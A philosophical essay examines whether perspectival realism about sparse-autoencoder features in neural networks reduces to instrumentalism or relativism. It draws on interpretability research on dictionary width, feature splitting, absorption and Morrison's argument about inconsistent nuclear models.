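# Does perspectival realism about neural network features collapse into instrumentalism or relativism?

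## What perspectival realism about network features claims

Perspectival realism is the view in the philosophy of science that scientists always gain knowledge from some perspective, with particular instruments and models, but that this knowledge is still of a world independent of them. Philosophers developed the view for the established sciences, where several successful models of one thing often disagree. Something similar now happens in research on artificial neural networks. To find out what a network represents, researchers train a second, much simpler network, a sparse autoencoder, to break the first one's internal states into parts that people can interpret, called features. The researchers choose the number of parts in advance, and a different number gives a different list. Perspectival realism about features is the proposal that several of these lists can be true of one network while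 each leaves something out.

Critics of perspectivism suspect that defenders of a position like this, when questioned, end up defending a more familiar one. To judge whether the critics are right, we need a precise statement of the position, which requires some background from machine learning and philosophy.

### Activations, latents and width

A language model reads text in short pieces called tokens. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers, the activation, for each token. A single position in this vector, called a "neuron", usually does not stand for one recognisable property of the text. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), an early and influential paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

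The explanation they favour is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own combination of neurons, or direction in the space of activations. A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at exact right angles to one another, but for many more that are nearly at right angles. Properties represented by these nearly perpendicular directions interfere with one another, but the interference is tolerable as long as few of them occur in the same input. Many properties are rare enough for that. Arabic script, for example, accounts for 0.13% of the tokens in that model's training data.

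A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo superposition. It has an encoder, which turns an activation into a longer list of numbers that are mostly zero, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation from that list. In the notation of Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, slightly simplified:

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(\mathbf{f}), \qquad \mathbf{f} = \sigma(W^{\mathrm{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}^{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W^{\mathrm{dec}}\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}^{\mathrm{dec}}$$

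Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the activation. The encoder multiplies it by a matrix $W^{\mathrm{enc}}$, adds a vector of offsets $\mathbf{b}^{\mathrm{enc}}$ and applies $\sigma$, which in the simplest designs replaces every negative result with zero. The output $\mathbf{f}$ has one number for each latent. The decoder multiplies each number by its latent's direction, a column of $W^{\mathrm{dec}}$, then adds the results and a second vector of offsets, $\mathbf{b}^{\mathrm{dec}}$, to get the reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$. Training minimises the loss $\mathcal{L}$. Its first term is the squared distance between the activation and the reconstruction. The function $S$ penalises activity among the latents (Bricken and colleagues add up the entries of $\mathbf{f}$), and $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy the researcher will give up for sparsity.

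A latent is a direction together with a rule for when it is active. The list of directions is called the dictionary, the number of latents is its width, and L0 is the average number of latents active on an input.

The sparsity term is necessary. *Methodological disaster zone*, a text hosted at Stanford University, points out that without it an SAE could come close to copying its input, which would not help anyone interpret the network. With it, the reconstruction is always lossy. The same text names uniqueness as a further conceptual problem, which becomes visible in the SAE's width. The researcher sets the width before training, and nothing in the loss refers to meaning or to what the network later does with the activation.

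Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries on 8 billion activations from a one-layer model with 512 neurons, at widths from 512 to 131,072. Their best-known example concerns base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as a string of letters, digits and two symbols. At width 512 they found one base64 latent, which seems to be active on every token of such a string. At width 4,096 they found three, which together cover about the same text. One responds mainly to letters and another mainly to digits. These two affect prediction differently because the tokeniser merges neighbouring digits into one token. One digit token therefore rarely follows another, and the digits latent raises the probability of a digit coming next much less than the letters latent does. The third responds to base64 strings that decode to ordinary text in ASCII, the standard code for English characters. The researchers worked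 this out after noticing its strong response to a token that encodes six spaces. At width 16,384 they found many more base64 latents. This replacement of one latent by several more specific ones is called feature splitting.

Does the network represent base64, three kinds of base64, or dozens? Bricken and colleagues make the realist conjecture that there is an idealised set of "true features", which a dictionary of unlimited width would return, and that a narrow dictionary describes the same features less specifically. But they take "an agnostic position" on whether features in general compose a model or are only a convenient description after the fact, while adding that similar latents in separately trained models suggest that features exist beyond any single model.

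Part of the difficulty is that "feature" has several meanings. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four things that researchers use the word for: neurons, directions in activation space, dictionary elements, and nodes in a circuit. Dictionary elements are the most common use at present. Philosophers who write about language models also disagree about what features are. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, treat them as directions that a model forms, while *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) takes them to be activation patterns that people can interpret. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, clarify the term with a distinction from the philosophy of mind. The vehicle of a representation is the internal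 item that does the representing, such as a direction, and the content is what it represents, such as positive sentiment or the Golden Gate Bridge.

The content sense of "feature" is the useful one for the dispute about realism. In this sense, a feature is a property of the input that the network itself represents, and a latent is a researcher's evidence for one. Calling every latent a feature settles the dispute by definition.

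### Giere's comparison with vision

The philosopher Ronald Giere gave perspectivism about science its contemporary form in his 2006 book *Scientific Perspectivism*. He began with a comparison to colour, which Massimi summarises in *Perspectivism* (2017). The colours people see come from a relation among a surface, the light and the human retina. A creature whose eyes respond to other wavelengths gets a different image of the same surface. Both images are of something real, but their character also depends on the light and the viewer's eyes.

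Scientific instruments are selective in the same way. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perspectivism in Science* describes Giere's example of two brain scanners. A CAT scan uses X-rays to show some of the brain's structure, whereas a PET scan detects gamma rays to show activity. Giere extended the point to theories, because a model also picks out some aspects of its target and ignores others. He concluded that scientists can claim at most that, according to a well-confirmed theory or a reliable instrument, "the world seems to be roughly such and such", not that their picture is complete and literally correct.

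A trained dictionary fits this description fairly well. It is an instrument with a limited range, and the range depends on how people built it. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) supports this with experiments in which SAEs failed to recover concepts whose geometry in activation space did not match the assumptions built into the SAE's design. An SAE redesigned around that geometry found concepts the others had missed. The paper concludes that no single SAE design works for everything, which is close to Giere's view of detectors.

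The scanner analogy fits differences in dictionary width less well. The two scanners respond to different radiation and are used to answer different questions about the brain, so nobody has to choose between their pictures. Two dictionaries of different widths are trained on the same activations with the same loss, and their users offer both as answers to the same question about what the network represents at that layer. One microscope at two magnifications might be a better comparison, since higher magnification explains why latents split as width increases. But Bricken and colleagues report that latents also merge, which makes the refinement from narrow to wide "more complex than a tree", and magnification does not obviously explain merging. The analogy with vision makes perspectival realism about features intelligible without showing that dictionaries of different widths are compatible.

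### The position in five theses

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy follows Stathis Psillos in defining scientific realism by three commitments: there is a world independent of minds and theories, people can have justified true beliefs about it, and scientific terms refer to it. It is doubtful that Giere counts as a realist by this definition, because he also wrote that "truth claims are always relative to a perspective". Massimi keeps all three commitments. On her account, perspectivism is a view about knowledge, the facts do not depend on perspective, and no one can use a perspective to certify its own claims as true.

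The commitment to an independent world is uncontroversial for a neural network's weights and activations. The weights are stored in a file, and anyone who runs the model on the same text gets essentially the same activations. The dispute is over whether there are facts about which properties these numbers represent. Even the firmly realist *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) treats this question as hard. It requires that the things a valid explanation names be real, as far as anyone knows, but grants that there may be no clear test of reality for features and argues from the success of science instead. Realism about features therefore has to be stated separately from realism about weights and activations. With the perspectival part added, it consists of five theses.

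1. Independence. Which properties of its input a network represents is a fact about the network. The fact holds whatever dictionary anyone trains, and it would hold if nobody trained one.
2. Reference. Researchers who describe a latent as responding to base64, and as evidence of a feature, mean this literally. They are talking about something the network represents, and with a good dictionary they often succeed in picking it out.
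3. Knowledge. From such a dictionary researchers can come to know that the network has certain features.
4. Situatedness. They can know this only from some perspective. The width of the dictionary, along with the sparsity penalty, the training data and the form of the encoder, helps to determine which features they find and how finely they divide them.
5. Plurality. Dictionaries of different widths can each give knowledge of this kind, and no single width gives the one complete and correct list.

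Independence, Reference and Knowledge are Psillos's commitments applied to features. An ordinary realist accepts all three and can also accept most of Situatedness as a claim about present methods, since nobody denies that width affects which features are found. Ordinary and perspectival realists first disagree over Plurality, which the perspectival realist has difficulty reconciling with Knowledge.

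In the base64 case, suppose one researcher concludes from the narrow dictionary that the network represents base64, and another concludes from the wider one that it represents letters in base64, digits in base64 and encoded text. Both can be right, if the network represents the general kind and the special kinds. They contradict each other if each adds that their list is complete. A perspectival realist therefore can treat a latent as evidence that the network has a feature, but has to treat the absence of a latent as weak evidence, or none, that the network lacks one. This means that a researcher could not use one dictionary to show that a network has no representation of some dangerous subject.

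"Perspective" also has a much narrower meaning here than in the general literature. Potochnik, reviewing Massimi's 2022 book *Perspectival Realism*, explains that for Massimi a perspective is the whole practice of a scientific community at a given time, including its knowledge claims, its experimental and theoretical resources, and the principles that justify them. Potochnik wonders how often communities negotiate across such large differences. This doubt carries little weight for dictionaries, because the differences between them are small and researchers compare them routinely.

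Another of Potochnik's doubts also applies to network features. Massimi distinguishes between representing from a vantage point and representing towards a vanishing point, as when the lines in several painters' pictures run to one spot on the horizon. Every dictionary has a vantage point, but the realist also needs dictionaries of different widths to be aimed at the same thing. Potochnik asks why a pluralist should expect that of any science. She notes that behavioural scientists in different fields define aggression differently and continue to do so.

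### Three readings of a valid width

Supporters of perspectival realism tend to summarize it as "every width is a valid view of the network". This can mean at least three things, some easier to defend than others.

Perspectival realism can be read as allowing a dictionary of any width to give a true view of the network's features. This reading is untenable. Smith (2024), in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, repeats an observation by Leo Gao of OpenAI that a wide enough dictionary could hold one latent for each data point. Such a dictionary would be a memorised copy of the data and would reveal nothing about what the network represents. A dictionary with a single latent would have to cover the whole of language with one direction. If both dictionaries give true views, calling a view true no longer rules anything out.

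It can also mean any width at which the dictionary meets a stated standard. Bricken and colleagues propose a standard with three parts. First, people can describe when each latent is active, in terms that hold up on varied data. Second, the latent's effects on the rest of the network make sense and agree with that description. Third, the latents together account for a significant share of what the layer does. Their Arabic-script latent, at width 4,096, is an example that meets the first two parts. Arabic script makes up 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active, and 98% of those on which its activity is high. When the researchers set the latent to zero, the model got worse at predicting Arabic text. The evidence about effects carries special weight because the SAE had no access to those effects during training.

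This standard sets no particular width, so several widths can pass and others can fail. But it is loose. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single measure of a good dictionary and found none that satisfied them. They relied instead on a mix of manual inspection, reconstruction error, how many latents are in use and how often, and toy models in which they already knew the answer. If defenders of Plurality leave the standard this vague, almost any dictionary can pass, and their position comes close to the reading on which every width counts.

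On the last reading, any width that serves some task qualifies. To flag every base64 string in a text stream, the one latent at width 512 is the convenient choice. To explain why the model rarely predicts two digit tokens in a row, the researcher needs the split at width 4,096. This is the most practical reading and probably the closest to how people work, but it does not address whether a dictionary is true. A dictionary could serve a task because its latents correspond to features or because they correlate with features well enough for the purpose, and success at the task does not show which.

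Perspectival realism needs the reading with a standard, because the other readings give no support for Knowledge. But meeting a standard that people adopt does not guarantee knowledge. Massimi argues that, for perspectives in general, meeting the standards of one's own perspective is necessary for knowledge but never sufficient, because knowledge also depends on the facts.

### Who holds what

Nobody appears to have defended perspectival realism about features under that name, judging from a few searches of arXiv and the web. The five theses are a reconstruction based on Massimi's account of science and on what interpretability researchers say and do. Several writers hold similar but not identical views.

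Williams and colleagues come closest to this view. They reject the assumption that a network has "One True Decomposition" and defend explanatory pluralism, the view that understanding a system often takes several models that suit different explanatory aims and do not reduce to one another. Their main comparison is with biology, where a neuron's firing is a simple activity at one level and the operation of ion channels at the level below, and neither level is more real than the other. Their position therefore includes Plurality and much of Situatedness.

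Their position on Knowledge is harder to classify. They want explanations that uncover actual causal mechanisms, which is a realist aim. Yet they also write that researchers should judge decompositions by how well these support causal understanding, prediction and intervention, not by how well they mirror the network's real structure. An instrumentalist could accept that standard. The comparison with biology is also less helpful for dictionary width than it first seems. Ion channels are parts of neurons, so descriptions of the two fit together easily, but the features in a wide dictionary are not always parts of the features in a narrow one.

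Leask and colleagues make a narrower argument, against the hope that SAEs find canonical units. These would form a unique and complete list of features that do not break down further. Their experiments are evidence against that hope, and they recommend trying several SAE widths and keeping the one that suits the task. They say they are uncertain whether canonical units exist. Their position is compatible with instrumentalism, and also with ordinary realism combined with the view that current SAEs are poor instruments.

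Smith, who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity, doubts what he calls the strong feature hypothesis. On this hypothesis, all of a network's representations are directions, and each of these directions stands for one simple concept a person could recognise. He accepts the weaker claim that many directions represent recognisable properties, and thinks the evidence for it is good.

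His doubts begin with what counts as a simple concept. He asks whether "dog" is simple or a compound of breeds and, if "greyhound" is simple too, which of the two the network should have. He imagines a model that represents coloured shapes using six features, three for colour and three for shape. A dictionary with spare capacity may instead learn nine latents, one for each combination. This is a problem for the view that wider dictionaries are closer to the truth, and also for Plurality, since the nine-latent dictionary might pass every test of interpretability while misdescribing how the model stores the information.

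Smith's other argument concerns knowledge that a system has but doesn't represent anywhere. A chess program may choose one move over another because of a long search through possible continuations, without any internal item that represents the reason. If much of what networks do is like this, a list of features leaves out a good deal, even if it combines the features found at every width. Perspectival realism is compatible with this, because Independence covers only the properties a network represents. But it would then be realism about a smaller part of the network than its supporters may have had in mind.

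The position could collapse into any of these neighbours. It becomes instrumentalism if the only reason to prefer one dictionary to another is that it is more useful for some purpose, because Knowledge then adds nothing. Margaret Morrison made roughly this charge against perspectival readings of the many models of the atomic nucleus. The position becomes relativism if two dictionaries support contradictory claims about one network and the perspectival realist calls both true, because "true" then means "true at this width", which contradicts Independence. It becomes ordinary realism if each width only reveals one aspect of a single set of facts that hold regardless of width, as Anjan Chakravartty has argued of scientific perspectives generally, because Plurality then describes only the instruments and the knowledge is no longer perspectival.

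## What changes when the dictionary is made wider

Whether perspectival realism collapses into instrumentalism or relativism depends partly on how the lists of features from dictionaries of different widths differ. If a wider dictionary only adds features, the shorter list is incomplete but doesn't conflict with the longer one. If a wider dictionary divides the same activations differently, the two lists may genuinely conflict about what the network represents. Leask and colleagues devised two methods for comparing dictionaries and found some differences of each kind.

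### Stitching one dictionary into another

Their main experiments use eight dictionaries trained on activations from layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI. Each dictionary is twice as wide as the one before, from 768 up to 98,304, but all are trained on the same 300 million tokens of web text with the same sparsity coefficient. To check that the results were not specific to GPT-2, they also used two published dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, a larger model from Google, with widths of 16,384 and 32,768.

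Because an SAE's reconstruction is a sum of contributions from its latents, a researcher can take a latent out of one dictionary and add its contribution to the reconstruction from another. Leask and colleagues call this SAE stitching. It works as follows:

1. For each latent in the wider dictionary, compute the cosine similarity between its direction and every direction in the narrower dictionary, and keep the highest value. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles.
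2. Add the latent to the narrower dictionary and measure the reconstruction error. If the error falls, the latent has supplied information that the narrower dictionary lacked. If the error rises, the narrower dictionary already covered that information and the sum now includes it twice.
3. Find the similarity at which the typical effect changes from a fall to a rise. Leask and colleagues settled on 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma. They call latents below the threshold novel latents and those above it reconstruction latents.
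4. Add all the novel latents to the narrower dictionary. Then link every pair of latents, one from each dictionary, whose similarity exceeds the threshold. Swap each linked group as a whole, taking out the narrower dictionary's members and putting in the wider dictionary's.

By the end, the narrower dictionary has turned into the wider one, and the researchers can see how the error and L0 changed along the way. The threshold is a shortcut, since testing every combination of latents would take too much computation. It also compares only the latents' directions, not the rules that determine when they are active. This is less of a problem than it could be, because latents whose directions have a similarity above 0.5 also tend to be active on the same inputs.

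Of the 1,536 latents in the second-narrowest GPT-2 dictionary, 657 (about 43%) are novel relative to the narrowest. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", and the closest latents in the narrowest dictionary have a similarity to it of only about 0.3. The narrowest dictionary's error is 3.29 on tokens where the "make sure" latent is active, compared with 2.70 on other tokens. The wider dictionary's error also rises on those tokens, but only half as much. Adding all the novel latents to the narrowest dictionary cuts its error by almost 10%. Random variation between training runs cannot explain most of the novel latents, because when Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of equal width, 94% of latents had a match with similarity above 0.7.

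The reconstruction latents add much less. Swapping them in almost always lowers L0, so the wider dictionary describes the same inputs with fewer active latents. The effect on error is less clear, because according to the main text swaps reduce it on average, but a plot in the appendix shows them generally increasing it.

The reconstruction error falls from 2.72 at width 768 to 1.14 at width 98,304, but each doubling helps less than the one before. The first lowers the error by 0.50 and the last by 0.07. Ordinary realists who hope that a wide enough dictionary will give a complete list of features can point to the falling error, but even the widest dictionary in the series does not come close to a perfect reconstruction.

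The 43% figure may also include latents that aren't novel. A latent that points along an equal mixture of three perpendicular directions has a similarity of about 0.58 to each of them. If the narrower dictionary already contains all three, the mixture adds nothing, but it still counts as novel because each similarity is below the 0.7 threshold. Measuring the error would reveal the mistake, but the threshold is used to avoid measuring the error for every latent.

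An SAE's design, as well as its width, affects which latents its dictionary contains. *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) compared several designs at the same width on artificial data built from 100 known directions. Wang and colleagues paired each dictionary's directions with the true ones and took the average cosine similarity. A standard SAE scored 0.48. A Matryoshka SAE puts its latents in order and trains the first few to rebuild the activation without the rest, then does the same for longer initial stretches of the list. Two versions of it scored 0.48 and 0.50. Wang and colleagues' own design, which applies this idea to every initial stretch, scored 0.81. On activations from Gemma 2 2B, where the true directions are unknown, it outperformed the Matryoshka design only on the earliest latents in the order. Leask and colleagues'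 43% comes from a single design, and another might give a different share.

### Taking latents apart with a second autoencoder

If features split in a wider dictionary, we would expect one latent in the narrow dictionary to be similar to several in the wide one. Leask and colleagues also found single latents in the wide dictionary that were similar to several in the narrow one. They suspected that the wide dictionary was combining things that the narrow one kept separate.

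To test this, they trained a "meta-SAE", which learns to rebuild the directions in another SAE's dictionary instead of the network's activations. They trained it on the 49,152 directions of the second-widest GPT-2 dictionary, and it learned 2,304 "meta-latents", of which about four are active for any one direction.

Their best-known example is a latent that responds to mentions of Albert Einstein. Its direction decomposes into meta-latents for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. A latent for rugby decomposes into sports, sports leagues, activities, references to Ireland, and words starting with R. The meta-latents for the Android operating system include mobile phones, operating systems, and Californian cities.

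These make more sense as descriptions of what the Einstein direction shares with other directions in the dictionary than as definitions, since Einstein's initial doesn't explain who he was. What directions share can include spelling and loose association as well as meaning.

The meta-SAE accounts for 55.47% of the variance in the directions, so nearly half of what distinguishes one direction from another is missing. Leask and colleagues also gave a language model, GPT-4o-mini, the descriptions of a latent's active meta-latents and asked it to pick the latent's own description from five options. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, where guessing would give 20%. But the four wrong options came from randomly chosen latents, so a rough idea of the topic would often be enough, and the model did not have to tell Einstein apart from another German physicist.

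The meta-latents also resemble the latents of a narrower dictionary, and this result matters more for the dispute about width. Leask and colleagues compared them with the latents of the 3,072-wide dictionary, an ordinary one trained on the network's activations, and found high similarities. They then replaced each meta-latent's direction with the most similar direction from an ordinary dictionary of about the same width and retrained only the encoder. The reconstruction got only slightly worse. Much of what the 49,152-wide dictionary contains can therefore be approximated using directions from a dictionary less than a tenth as wide.

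The experiment does not show that the narrow dictionary has the basic features and the wide one has compounds of them. A meta-SAE is itself an SAE whose width and sparsity a researcher chose, and different choices would presumably yield different parts. A successful decomposition of the Einstein direction also does not show that the network builds its representation of Einstein from "scientist" and "German" when it processes his name. That representation might merely lie close to those directions because he has so much in common with other German scientists.

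### Why training splits hierarchies

Many features that a network might represent are nested, as "labrador" is nested in "dog". According to Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, the loss that the SAE minimises prevents even a wide dictionary from having a latent for each, if training has worked as intended.

Suppose, for example, that a network represents "dog" and "labrador" by perpendicular directions, each with strength 1 whenever the concept is present. A dictionary with one latent along each direction reconstructs the activation for a labrador perfectly, with both latents active at strength 1. The sparsity penalty in this version of the loss is proportional to the total activity, which is 2. If the labrador latent instead points halfway between the two directions, and the dog latent is inactive whenever the dog is a labrador, the loss is lower even though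 the network hasn't changed, because the reconstruction is still perfect but the total activity is only $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41.

Dorrell derives a general condition that any dictionary has to meet at a minimum of this loss. For two latents it comes to

$$1 - \cos\theta \;\le\; \frac{\max\,\{\,z_{\text{labrador}} : z_{\text{dog}} = 0\,\}}{\operatorname{mean}(z_{\text{labrador}})}$$

where $z$ is a latent's activity on an input and $\theta$ is the angle between the two directions. The numerator is the highest activity that the labrador latent reaches on inputs where the dog latent is off. Since every labrador is a dog, a labrador latent nested inside a dog latent is never active on such inputs, and the right-hand side is zero. Then $\cos\theta$ has to be 1, which means that the two latents point the same way and are really one latent. A properly nested pair cannot survive.

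Real dictionaries resolve this in two ways. In feature splitting, the dog latent disappears and each breed gets its own. In feature absorption, the dog latent remains but responds only to dogs whose breeds don't have their own latents. In a well-known case of absorption, a latent for words starting with S stays off for the word "short", which has its own latent. Dorrell treats absorption as a form of splitting in which one of the specific categories is "none of the others". Earlier, *A is for Absorption* (2024) had proved for a simplified pair of nested features that the sparsity part of the loss falls steadily as absorption increases. *C²R* (2026) similarly traces both splitting and absorption to the loss, which measures sparsity one input at a time and does nothing to keep the choice of latents consistent across inputs.

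The same reasoning applies as the dictionary gets wider. Whenever two latents are active on one input, a single latent aimed at that activation could reconstruct it just as well with less total activity, provided there is a latent to spare. Dorrell shows that, in the limit, a dictionary can minimise the loss by giving every data point its own latent, which is Gao's memorised copy of the data. Fewer latents are enough if several activations lie on one ray from the decoder's offset vector, and activations very close to that vector need none. Real dictionaries are nowhere near this limit. One latent for each token of Leask and colleagues' training text would mean 300 million latents. But the limit shows that the loss does not favour dictionaries that stop at the features a network represents.

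Dorrell checked the condition on a 24,576-wide dictionary for the same layer of GPT-2 Small. He found no violations among about 14 million pairs of frequently active latents on the kind of text the SAE was trained on, but he did find some on French Wikipedia. One latent, which picks out French loan words in English text, was active so widely there that a latent for words like "as" and "like" was never active without it. So latents can fail the condition. It is lenient, however, because a single input on which the specific latent is active without the general one can be enough for a pair to pass, so almost-nested pairs may go undetected. The theory also describes an ideal dictionary, without the limits that a real encoder imposes.

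Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, seem at first to contradict this. They assume that each activation is a sum of a few "atomic" features from a fixed set, and prove that, under certain conditions, wider dictionaries recover more of these atoms, beginning with the most common. The proof also covers nested features, so a wide enough dictionary should have some latents that respond to a parent feature and others that respond to its children.

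I think the conflict is mostly about how sparsity enters the problem.

In Dorrell's version, every unit of activity adds to the loss, so silencing the general latent always removes some of that penalty. Peng and colleagues instead allow a fixed number of latents to be active on each input, with no penalty for using all of them. If that number is large enough, the general latent can stay active. Their experiments fit this explanation. They trained dictionaries on embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, and found that a latent for the prefix "a" deteriorated as the dictionary widened, then recovered at still larger widths. When they allowed the narrower dictionaries as many active latents as the widest, the deterioration disappeared. They suggest that splitting may mainly result from too tight a limit on active latents.

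The two theories agree that sparsity causes the splitting but disagree about whether a better setting can prevent it. Peng and colleagues' guarantee requires an allowance that suits the number of atoms the network combines in one activation. Nobody knows that number for a real network, if such a number exists. Leask and colleagues trained their GPT-2 dictionaries with a penalty on activity, the case Dorrell's theory describes.

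Ordinary quality scores do not reveal the problem. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of benchmarks for SAEs, compares dictionaries with roughly 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents. Wider dictionaries generally did better on reconstruction and automated ratings of interpretability, but absorption got worse in every design, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs. Someone who chose a dictionary by the first two scores would tend to get one with more gaps in its general latents.

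The number of latents devoted to a subject is also an unreliable guide to the network. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an SAE, trained in the usual way, that had 593 latents clustered around one direction along which the activations vary a great deal. Another SAE, trained to preserve the network's output and its later activations, had two. The first SAE's count therefore doesn't show that the network makes 593 distinctions there.

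The SAE's loss favours splitting a latent whether or not the network has a general feature, so a split is little evidence about the network. Dorrell therefore thinks that splitting is probably not evidence that networks lack hierarchies. How a latent splits can still be informative. The base64 latent divided along a line that also matters to the model's predictions, even though those predictions played no part in the SAE's training. A realist can reasonably treat that division as a discovery about the network while attributing the disappearance of the general latent to the SAE.

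### Omission, refinement and recombination

A narrow dictionary and a wide one can differ in three ways, each with different implications for whether both lists of features could be true.

Omission is the simplest case. The wide dictionary has a latent for "make sure", and the narrow one has nothing that plays the same role. The narrow dictionary seems to give a partial view, because a missing latent is little or no evidence that the network lacks the feature. It is hard to establish that a given latent is an omission. Low similarity is not enough, for the reason given above. The evidence is strongest where adding the latent also lowers the error, as happens when the "make sure" latent's neighbours below the threshold are added as a group.

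In refinement, several latents in the wide dictionary divide up the inputs that one latent in the narrow dictionary covers. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) adds that the specific latents should hardly overlap, because an input in the overlap would activate several of them and raise the sparsity cost. Most refinement also looks like a partial view, since a network can represent both dogs and labradors, or both base64 and the digits in it.

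One exception is a dog latent that doesn't fire on labradors. Taken literally, this gap is evidence of a feature that means "dog other than a labrador", which competes with the claim that the network represents dogs in general. The theory of absorption gives a reason not to take the gap literally, but that reason comes from knowing how SAEs work and can't be found by inspecting the dictionary.

The latent from the narrower dictionary can also be the misleading one. In one of Peng and colleagues' 4,096-wide dictionaries, a latent responds to mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and questions about the robots in the *Transformers* films. Their 131,072-wide dictionary has separate latents for these. They call the narrow dictionary's latent a "molecule", a mixture of atoms that saves space in a small dictionary. If they are right, it was a mistake to take that latent as evidence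 of a single feature, and the wide dictionary corrects it. But they reach this conclusion by using the wide dictionary's latents as stand-ins for the atoms, so it is not independent evidence that wider dictionaries are closer to the truth.

Recombination is the difference that most resembles a rival account. A latent in the wide dictionary joins things that the narrow dictionary keeps separate, as in Smith's example of the coloured shapes. *Tree SAE* (2026) distinguishes this from splitting and points out that one latent for a combination can give the same reconstruction as separate latents for its parts, with a lower L0. An SAE may therefore learn the combination even if the network stores the parts independently.

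Suppose one researcher uses the narrow dictionary to argue that the network represents colour and shape separately, and another uses the wide one to argue that it represents each coloured shape as a unit. If these are claims about how the network stores the information, at most one of them is right. They conflict even if neither researcher says that their list of features is complete. This distinguishes recombination from omission and from ordinary cases of refinement.

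The Einstein latent is harder to classify. A combination of blue and square is nothing beyond its parts, but Einstein is a particular person whom many texts mention, and a network could well represent him in addition to scientists and Germans. In that case both dictionaries would be partly right. Stitching and meta-SAEs cannot settle whether it does, because they compare directions and reconstruction errors. Better evidence would come from testing whether changing the activation along the Einstein direction affects later layers, and so the model's output, in ways that changing it along the directions for its parts does not.

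## The objection that realism adds nothing to usefulness

A realist and an instrumentalist could train the same dictionaries, run the same tests on them and choose the same width for a given job. The realist would also claim that the chosen latents are evidence of properties the network represents, and the instrumentalist would ask what that claim adds. The philosopher Margaret Morrison asked perspectivists about physics a similar question in a 2011 paper on inconsistent models, and concluded that their realism amounts to no more than instrumentalism.

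### Morrison's argument about the atomic nucleus

Physicists use several models of the atomic nucleus. The liquid drop model treats it as a drop of incompressible fluid, which helps to explain how fission releases energy. In the shell model, protons and neutrons occupy concentric shells, and certain "magic" numbers of them (2, 8, 20, 28, 50 and so on) fill the shells. In the cluster model, they gather in clusters that contain equal, even numbers of each. Massimi (2018), in *Perspectival modeling*, discusses Morrison's argument at length, and on the basis of that discussion it can be set out in five steps:

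1. Each of these models succeeds at some of the calculations that physicists need.
2. As descriptions of what a nucleus is, they contradict one another. A nucleus can't be both a fluid without parts and a set of shells.
3. At most one of them is therefore true as such a description, and the others succeed without being true.
4. So a model's success does not show that it is true.
5. A perspectivist who calls each model true from its own perspective has only its success to offer as evidence. The claim then amounts to saying that physicists do well to use this model for these problems, which an instrumentalist already believes.

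Morrison challenges the inference that a theory's success is a sign of its truth. Most scientific realists rely on this inference because nobody can check a theory against the world except through more observations and more theory. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Giere had already weakened the inference. He thought scientists should call a model similar to its target, in the respects and to the degree that suit their purposes, rather than true. This leaves him vulnerable to Morrison's argument, because how much similarity is enough depends on those purposes.

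A realist can reply that each model is only approximately true. Perhaps the liquid drop model is right about the energy released in fission and wrong that the nucleus is a fluid. Massimi points out that this reply fails if the parts that two models get right attribute inconsistent essential properties to the nucleus. She also thinks the argument mainly threatens realists who take every successful model to describe essential properties of its target. Morrison herself grants that perspectival models are often "complementary rather than contradictory".

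### The same argument about dictionaries

Suppose that SAE dictionaries of several widths replace the nuclear models. Each succeeds by the usual measures, since it reconstructs activations with a small error, has few latents active at a time, and is useful for some task. The first step of the argument therefore carries over easily.

The step about contradiction applies only partly here. Two dictionaries can both be right if they differ by omission, and usually if they differ by refinement. Recombination can produce a real conflict, which raises a separate problem about incompatible truths, but the objection from usefulness doesn't depend on such conflicts.

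An instrumentalist can make this objection without pointing to contradictions, because success is weaker evidence of truth for a dictionary than for a nuclear model. A nuclear model gains support when it predicts measurements that weren't used to build it. An SAE is trained to optimise reconstruction error and sparsity, so good scores on them mainly show that the training worked. Usefulness for a task seems to be more independent evidence, but if a researcher tries six dictionary widths and keeps the one that does best, its success is partly due to the selection.

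A realist about features has most reason to resist the last step, which assumes that success is the only evidence. Researchers can stop a network halfway through a computation, change any number in it and let it continue, whereas nuclear physicists can do nothing comparable. How much this helps the realist depends on whether such experiments can detect a dictionary that is successful but wrong.

### Dictionaries that succeed without being true

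Interpretability researchers have a thought experiment, sometimes called the "fat giraffe", about such a dictionary. In it, a network draws whichever animal a user names. The first thirty layers identify the requested animal and reduce it to fifty numbers, for furriness, size, tail length and so on. The next thirty layers use these numbers to compute the shapes in the drawing, and no part of them is specific to giraffes.

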